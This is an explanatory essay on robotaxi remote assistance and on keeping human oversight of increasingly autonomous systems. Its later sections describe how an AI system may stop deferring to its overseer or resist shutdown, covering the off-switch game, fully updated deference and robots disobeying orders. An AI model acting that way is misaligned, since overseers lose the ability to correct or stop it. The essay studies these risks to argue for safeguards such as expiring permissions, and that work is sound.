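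| Nuro | United States | US | 200 | No |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed | No |

When a car is standing still and a remote assistant takes several seconds to answer, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters, provided that the car checks its surroundings again before moving. Markey's office considers the delays a serious risk and points out that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer for helpers abroad, but for remote assistance this worry looks overstated. Delay matters much more for remote driving. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, the delay at which research cited by the office suggests remote driving can become dangerous. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving at that speed, gave no figure for its delay.

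Licensing is a more reasonable concern. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. The company trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and gives the most complex cases, such as collisions, to staff in the United States. These measures may well be enough for judging whether a lane is blocked, but they are less clearly enough for answering questions about local traffic law.

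Shifts also differ a lot between companies. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. A company that modelled its operators' fatigue could test whether these differences affect the quality of their answers, but none of the seven has published such a comparison.

None of them disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help either. The best-known public figure dates from November 2023, when Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, said its cars needed help about every four to five miles. GM announced the following year that it would stop funding Cruise, so the figure is useful only as history.

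### How many cars 70 helpers can serve

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. It has since expanded from six cities to 14, so both numbers have probably changed.

Suppose each request occupies a helper for 30 seconds. One helper can then answer 120 requests an hour, and 70 helpers can answer 8,400. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, that is 2.8 requests per car per hour, which would keep every helper busy all the time.

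Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles in an average hour, so 70 helpers would have reached their limit at one request every 2.8 miles. At Cruise's 2023 rate, the fleet would have sent between 4,800 and 6,000 requests an hour and kept the helpers busy 57% to 71% of the time. But cars drive much more at some hours than others. In an hour with twice the average mileage, requests at the same rate per mile would have exceeded what 70 people could handle.

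Waits begin before that limit because requests arrive unevenly. If 60 requests arrive in one half-minute and 80 in the next, ten helpers are idle at first and ten cars have to wait afterwards. The helpers can't save up their idle time. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, gives the average effect if requests arrive independently and vary in length around 30 seconds:

| Requests per car per hour | Helpers' time in use | Requests that wait | Average wait |
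|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 80% | 5% | 0.1 seconds |
| 2.52 | 90% | 29% | 1.2 seconds |
| 2.66 | 95% | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 2.77 | 99% | 90% | 39 seconds |

Large teams cope well with ordinary randomness, so waits stay short until the helpers are almost fully occupied, then grow very quickly. Requiring certificates for particular tasks makes the team effectively smaller. If the helpers were split into two groups of 35, each able to answer only its own half of the requests, the average wait with helpers busy 90% of the time would be 3.8 seconds instead of 1.2.

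The formula fails when many cars ask for help for the same reason at the same time. Suppose a power cut affects 829 cars, and each car reaches a dark traffic signal after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation there. The 70 helpers can answer 140 requests a minute, enough to keep only 280 cars moving. Another 70 cars are being helped, and the remaining 479 stand still and wait an average of 3.4 minutes for a helper.

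Doubling the staff would cut that wait to about 28 seconds. If the cars instead asked for help at only one in five dark signals, they would send at most about 80 requests a minute, and the original 70 helpers could easily keep up. For this kind of surge, asking fewer questions is more effective than hiring more people, as long as the cars can handle the other signals safely. Another option is to take cars off the road. Zoox tracks how busy its helpers are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more helpers or move requests to another centre.

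### Dark signals in San Francisco

Waymo met a surge of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait until they get an answer. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services:

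- **Around noon:** the first signals failed. The cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **About 5 p.m.:** requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Helpers took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its service, and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The number of stops overstates the effect of the slow answers because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion.

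Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Nobody can calculate a success rate from that figure without the number of failed or badly delayed attempts.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on one Saturday, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. In seven incidents, driverless cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency believes its staff were too busy to record many other incidents.

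The emergency also overloaded Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, a large majority of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A fleet operator can't solve the problem by moving hotline staff to remote assistance, because a disaster increases demand for both at once.

Answering each car separately may not clear a jam. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a helper might have to free one car before a second could act on the helper's answer. If the queue doesn't account for where the cars are, a helper may answer a car that has no room to move.

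By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and had given them a way to mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there need less confirmation. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. In CAS terms, Waymo relaxed a tentative limit in its autonomy profile for a particular situation.

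This should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily after an earthquake, when the cars may all need help with a different problem. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them. At a later hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its stopped cars.

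### A wrong answer about a school bus

In San Francisco, the helpers answered too slowly, but a quick answer can also cause harm if it is wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a helper the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, the helper, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, but nobody was hurt.

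Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the helper had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations are less likely because the helper was in Michigan, one of Waymo's US sites, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds. The bus had also been stopped long enough for four vehicles to pass it, which makes an outdated picture even less likely. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

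The car's ability to reject remote guidance couldn't be relied on here. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject an answer about what it was unsure of, because it has no other reliable information to check the answer against.

It could still give weight to its own doubt. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the bus's signals were active, and helpers answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

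0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

With these invented figures, the car should keep waiting and ask another helper, because passing a loading school bus is far worse than losing half a minute. If the car just accepted the first answer, it would discard the evidence it already had. The designer could also reduce the risk by requiring two helpers to agree before the car passes, while letting either one keep it stopped.

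The main software repairs came before this incident. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars that passed school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated its software on November 17 and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The recall that followed covered 3,067 vehicles. School officials in Austin reported another incident two days after the wrong answer in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on March 25.

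Waymo's stated policy is to withdraw a remote helper's certification immediately after a mistake and require retraining. This may correct carelessness, but it does little if the camera view was poor or the question was confusing. In November 2025, Waymo announced that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had confirmed that its remote assistance programme followed the industry's best practice on training and procedure (Waymo, 2025). A company can meet that standard without knowing how often its helpers are wrong. It could measure this by sending them recorded scenes with known answers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report on those incidents to take one to two years.

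### Rules in California

Under the 2018 rules that California used until 2026, the DMV could respond to such problems only by suspending or revoking a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path, and the company lost its driverless permits.

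The state adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) set out the main requirements for remote operations:

- **Staff:** remote assistants need training, certification and a valid driving licence. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers must have held a licence for three years and have no negligent-driving points.
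- **Emergency calls:** from July 1, 2026, somebody who knows the car's situation must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- **Emergency zones:** officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.
- **Safety case:** a company that wants to run cars without drivers must describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delays. It must also show that it has tested its operations with those delays.
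- **Penalties:** the DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or hours without withdrawing its whole permit.

The 30-second rule addresses the dispatchers' long waits on hold, but it sets no limit on how long a car may wait for a helper. The new reporting rules will not cover most such waits either, because companies must report an "immobilisation" only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco would not meet that definition.

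The Public Utilities Commission collects data on every stop of two minutes or more that a car can't end without outside help. Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports on these stops but released the December total voluntarily. San Francisco wants the commission to reject such claims, since planners need to know where cars stop and for how long. The request seems fair, because the stops happen on public roads and the city's crews have to work around them.

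### Federal proposals and German law

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but regulators learn little from these reports about requests for help that don't end in a crash. Zoox is a partial exception because the federal exemption for its purpose-built robotaxi expressly permits remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting.

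In February 2026, the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the transport department to investigate helpers based abroad. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the safety agency to investigate the whole industry and said the senator was preparing a bill covering helpers' locations, qualifications and connection delays, as well as reporting requirements. Public data on how often vehicles request help would probably be the most useful step, because without it regulators can't judge whether 70 helpers are enough.

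In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to regulate how driverless cars get help from humans. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe state, propose possible manoeuvres, and send a human "technical supervisor" the data needed to approve one. It must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This is close to verified autonomy, with both the car and the supervisor able to veto a manoeuvre. As the school-bus case shows, though, the car can't refuse a dangerous manoeuvre if it has accepted the supervisor's mistaken report that there is no danger.

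### Who changes the cars' permissions

None of the seven companies' replies to Markey describes cars that learn from helpers' answers what they may do without help, as a competence-aware system would. The companies that explain how their cars come to need less help say that engineers make the changes and distribute them as software.

Motional comes closest to learning from its helpers. It can turn the paths that people have reviewed into training data for the whole fleet. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Motional credits better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres for the drop. In the terms used earlier, the cars are learning a skill. The percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. Suppose there were 100 per 1,000 trips in 2022, 10 of them for other reasons. If those 10 stayed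 constant, the total would have fallen to about 11, but if they grew to 100, it would have risen to about 106.

After the power cut, Waymo updated its whole fleet directly, allowing cars to proceed with less confirmation during a known outage. Its helpers had been answering the cars' questions about dark traffic signals, but those answers didn't automatically remove the need to keep asking.

Updating the fleet through central software releases lets engineers test a change before any car uses it, apply it everywhere at once and withdraw it if it goes wrong. If each car learned from its own helpers, two identical taxis might behave differently at the same intersection. A helper who answers a question about one signal has seen only a few seconds of video, which is a poor basis for deciding what 3,000 cars may do. As the approval studies showed, a high acceptance rate may be weak evidence of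 safety.

The drawback is that an outdated check can stay in place until it causes trouble. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks when its fleet was much smaller, and started changing them only after they had contributed to gridlock. An operator could use the CAS idea more modestly, by having software send engineers the questions that helpers almost always answer the same way. The engineers could compare those answers with what happened on the road and simulate a surge of the same question across the fleet before deciding whether the cars still need to ask it.

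## Keeping human oversight as autonomy grows

Robotaxi companies want their cars to need less help each year, and a CAS is designed with the same aim. Its planner penalises human involvement, so it favours autonomy levels that require less of it. If the system succeeds, people check fewer of its actions and give less feedback, so the estimates that justified the reduced checking rely on increasingly old feedback.

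Suppose a supervisor watches a car make 300 left turns without overriding any, and then allows l3. Under the counting formula, the estimated override rate is 1/302, or 0.3%. If nobody watches after that, the estimate will still be 0.3% a year later, even if a hedge has grown across the car's view. Resuming supervision would correct the estimate only slowly. If the supervisor watched another 50 turns and overrode ten, it would rise to 11/352, or 3%, which is below both cut-offs in the journal article's simulations. Using only the latest 50 turns would give an estimate of 21%.

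### Who takes permissions away

The design of a CAS gives good reason to doubt that it will optimise its supervisor away. The planner chooses only among the levels in the autonomy profile, and only a person can add one. Basich and colleagues assume that the human always has sole authority, and their model contains no action that disables the brake pedal.

That determines who may widen the system's permissions but leaves open who may narrow them. Gated exploration only adds levels of autonomy. Basich and colleagues assume that the supervisor's limits never change, so in their theory a level never needs to be removed.

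Standing permissions accumulate over time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking the user, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in effect allows almost any command.

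### The off-switch game

A hard limit keeps people involved whether or not their help benefits the machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine that tries to benefit its user would leave its off switch working.

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know exactly. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The expected value is the mean of U.
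- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human, who knows U, then allows the action or switches the robot off.

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either alternative. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, acting at once is worth 1, and waiting adds

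Δ = σ · φ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Chance the action is harmful | Gain from waiting | Gain if asking costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.046 |

If asking a question carries no penalty, the robot always has some reason to wait. With a penalty of 0.05, that reason disappears once σ falls below about 0.85. Confidence and a penalty for using the supervisor's time are enough to make the robot stop asking, even if it has no hostility to the supervisor. A CAS planner includes that penalty from the start.

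Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the robot treating the human's choice as evidence about U. If the robot treats a press of the switch as a random event with a fixed probability, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

A basic CAS is close to the lightning case. It predicts how often a person will refuse, but a refusal doesn't change its estimate of how dangerous the action is. In the 2020 version, once the car is allowed to use l3 and l3 costs no more than asking, asking first can never lower the expected cost, so only the permissions keep the person involved. Asking can lower the expected cost if the car treats an override as evidence about a hidden lane, as in the partially observable example.

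### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the stakes. The gain from waiting falls to Δ − e(1 + 2Δ), so waiting is worthwhile only if e is below Δ/(1 + 2Δ). That limit is 22% when σ is 2, 7% when σ is 1, and 0.4% when σ is 0.5. A confident robot should therefore wait for a person's decision only if that person is very reliable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off with a milder model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

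In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. At each step, the robot infers what the human wants from the orders so far, then decides whether to obey. The best robot always obeys if the human always gives the best order, but does better by sometimes disobeying if the human sometimes errs. In the long run, it obeys only as often as the orders are right, for example 80% of the time if the human gives the best order 80% of the time.

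On this account, falling obedience is a sign of successful learning, but only if the robot's model is right. In the group's simulations, a robot whose model lacked features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Irrelevant extra features made it obey more than it should have. Missing features are a serious problem for the approach, because a designer can easily leave out something like door type.

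Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders without question and checks whether its model can explain each one taken alone. A model with the right features can nearly always do this, so if the robot's model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't.

### Deference that runs out

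The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only while it expects to learn something from the human. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on its best estimate. If that estimate is wrong in a way the robot can't represent, it will still calculate that deferring further has no value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a similar point, that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide alone.

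One reply is that people keep learning things, so even a robot that knew its user's preferences perfectly could lack a fact that the user has. For example, a user who has just seen black ice knows something that isn't in any record of past approvals. The robot can therefore grow more certain about what the user wants and still be uncertain about today's road.

This seems right for roads, but the argument is weaker when the machine sees more than the person does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to players who see different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result as showing that private information can lead an agent to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's goals.

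A designer could also make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, past a certain point, this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Asking less often can help. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to asking and overseeing. In one case, the robot does best by asking only when its private information is bad, because the human can then treat the question as a warning. If it asks every time, the human can't tell good proposals from bad ones and may stop both.

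For a car or a delivery robot, a hard limit on what it may do alone is probably the strongest safeguard, because the limit still holds when the robot is confidently wrong. But it only helps if the person who has to take over can still do the task.

### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The operator has to watch for rare failures and take over in the cases the designer couldn't automate. Skills fade without use, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research that found even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

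Later studies measured some of the skill loss that can follow automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while many struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI in some procedures. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

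Fading human skills matter in a CAS for two reasons. The framework relies on human control (l0) to guarantee that the machine can always finish its task, and it estimates where a takeover leads (τ) from earlier takeovers. If a driver last passed a parked truck by hand two years ago, the car's plan may depend on a skill the driver has lost.

### How users of AI agents change with experience

Software agents provide far more data on long-term supervision than robots do. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one than less experienced users do, but they interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between two user messages) compared with 5%.

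So a fall in approvals needn't mean that people have stopped supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind those figures, treats the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but not all interruptions are objections. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

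As turns get longer, users can interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about five actions per prompt when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. These figures compare users by expertise at the task, not by time spent with the tool. But if turns lengthened in the same way as users spent more time with the tool, the interruption rate would fall from 1% of actions to 0.75%.

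Better agents also need fewer interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Experience may also change what people check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions this way more often, as did, surprisingly, those who knew of security or privacy incidents. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts.

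There is little direct evidence that these users are losing skills. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their code, but the survey did not measure whether they had.

Many users now see few prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default on most of its individual and team plans. In Cursor, a competing coding tool, only about 7% of chats under automated review interrupt the user at all. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant confirmation, but points out that Anthropic's reviewer still misses some dangerous commands. When prompts are rare, people might judge each one more carefully, or less well because they are out of practice.

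### Permissions that expire

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, over half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A competence-aware system could have these properties, but its designer has to put the safeguards outside the planner, because a planner that treats supervision only as a penalty will never choose extra supervision for its own sake.

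The simplest safeguard is to give each permission an end date:

1. When the person allows a level, the car stores the date, the software version and the evidence behind the request.
2. The person can withdraw the level at any time, without giving a reason.
3. After 90 days, the level lapses unless the person renews it. Silence counts as a refusal.
4. Before asking for renewal, the car collects new supervised runs. Older ones don't count.

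If supervisors refuse to renew autonomy levels they no longer support, no unwanted permission lasts longer than 90 days. This partly restores the level-safety guarantee for supervisors who change their minds.

To rule out a 5% override rate with 95% confidence, the car needs 59 supervised turns without an override. For a taxi that makes 1,000 left turns a month, that is about 6% of a month's turns. But a supervisor with 95% consistency overrides 2.5% of good turns by mistake, so a perfect car would pass this test only 22% of the time. Somebody would have to review the overrides and discount the mistaken ones.

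Answering renewal requests also takes effort. If the car needed separate renewals for each of the 150 combinations of situation and action in the overtaking simulation, the person would answer about 12 requests a week and might start agreeing out of habit. A designer could group similar cases and require more frequent renewals for driving in the oncoming lane than for driving on quiet roads.

### Random supervised runs

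Between renewals, the operator can pick some trips at random and have someone watch them at l2. The table shows how likely this is to reveal a problem in a month with 1,000 turns.

| Turns supervised | Chance of an override if the person objects to 10% of turns | If they object to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Watching 20 turns can catch a large change at low cost, but it will usually miss a small one. With the intersection costs used earlier, it adds 20 to the monthly cost, plus 10 for each override. Watching a driverless taxi would cost more because it would need a person in the car or a remote monitor.

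The operator should sample the trips to inspect after the car has planned its route. Otherwise the planner may route around an intersection where l3 is unavailable, so the difficult places are never inspected.

Milli and colleagues describe a formal model of a similar safeguard, in which a robot obeys without question at random times. They let the frequency of these times shrink to zero so that the robot's own judgment eventually brings its full benefit. To preserve oversight, the frequency should stop at some minimum above zero, and the operator has to accept permanently losing some of that benefit.

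### Demotion after a failure or an update

A car should lose autonomy faster than it gains it. After a collision or a near miss, it could immediately drop l3 for that action in similar situations, without asking anyone. The drawback is that competent cars sometimes lose permissions too.

A single override is weaker evidence than a collision. If the car dropped a level after any override in its 20 random turns, a perfect car would drop a level in 40% of months because of mistakes by a supervisor who is 95% consistent. Waiting for two overrides would reduce this to 9%, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a car with a 10% objection rate from 88% to 61%.

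Claude Code has a simple version of this rule. If its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program returns to manual approval. This involves a person again, though that person may not review the actions carefully.

A software update should also lead to demotion, because the system's record comes from the old software. Ruling out a 1% override rate again takes 299 turns without an override, so a taxi with monthly updates would spend 30% of its turns under supervision. A fleet of 100 identical cars could split those turns, at about three each. Sharing works well for counting failures but less well for predicting overrides, because supervisors differ. Engineers could also exempt permissions that an update doesn't affect, if they can be sure which those are.

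### Practice, and limits that learning can't change

Watching a car drive doesn't maintain a person's driving skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. Twenty manual practice turns a month, at a cost of 10 each, would add 200. With the 20 random supervised turns, the total is 220, more than a fifth of the 1,000 the car saves by making its turns at l3 instead of l2. An out-of-practice driver may also make mistakes during the practice, so the rarest and most dangerous situations are better practised in a simulator.

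Neither learning nor everyday consent should be able to change some limits. The designer can keep a second list, F, of the autonomy levels that law, ethics and engineering allow, and let the planner use only levels in both κ and F. The car never asks for permission to use a level outside F. Claude Code's automated mode has a similar list of "hard denies", which block actions such as sending private code to an outside destination. A user who still wants to take a blocked action has to leave the mode or run the command personally. The mode also ignores users' broadest standing permissions while it is on.

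Fixed limits are sometimes wrong, and then someone has to do the task by hand until engineers change the rule. They can also be too simple. Milli and colleagues point out that a car shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident, so it isn't enough for F to include the rule that a person can always take the wheel. The rule has to specify who may take over, and the car has to be able to recognise them.
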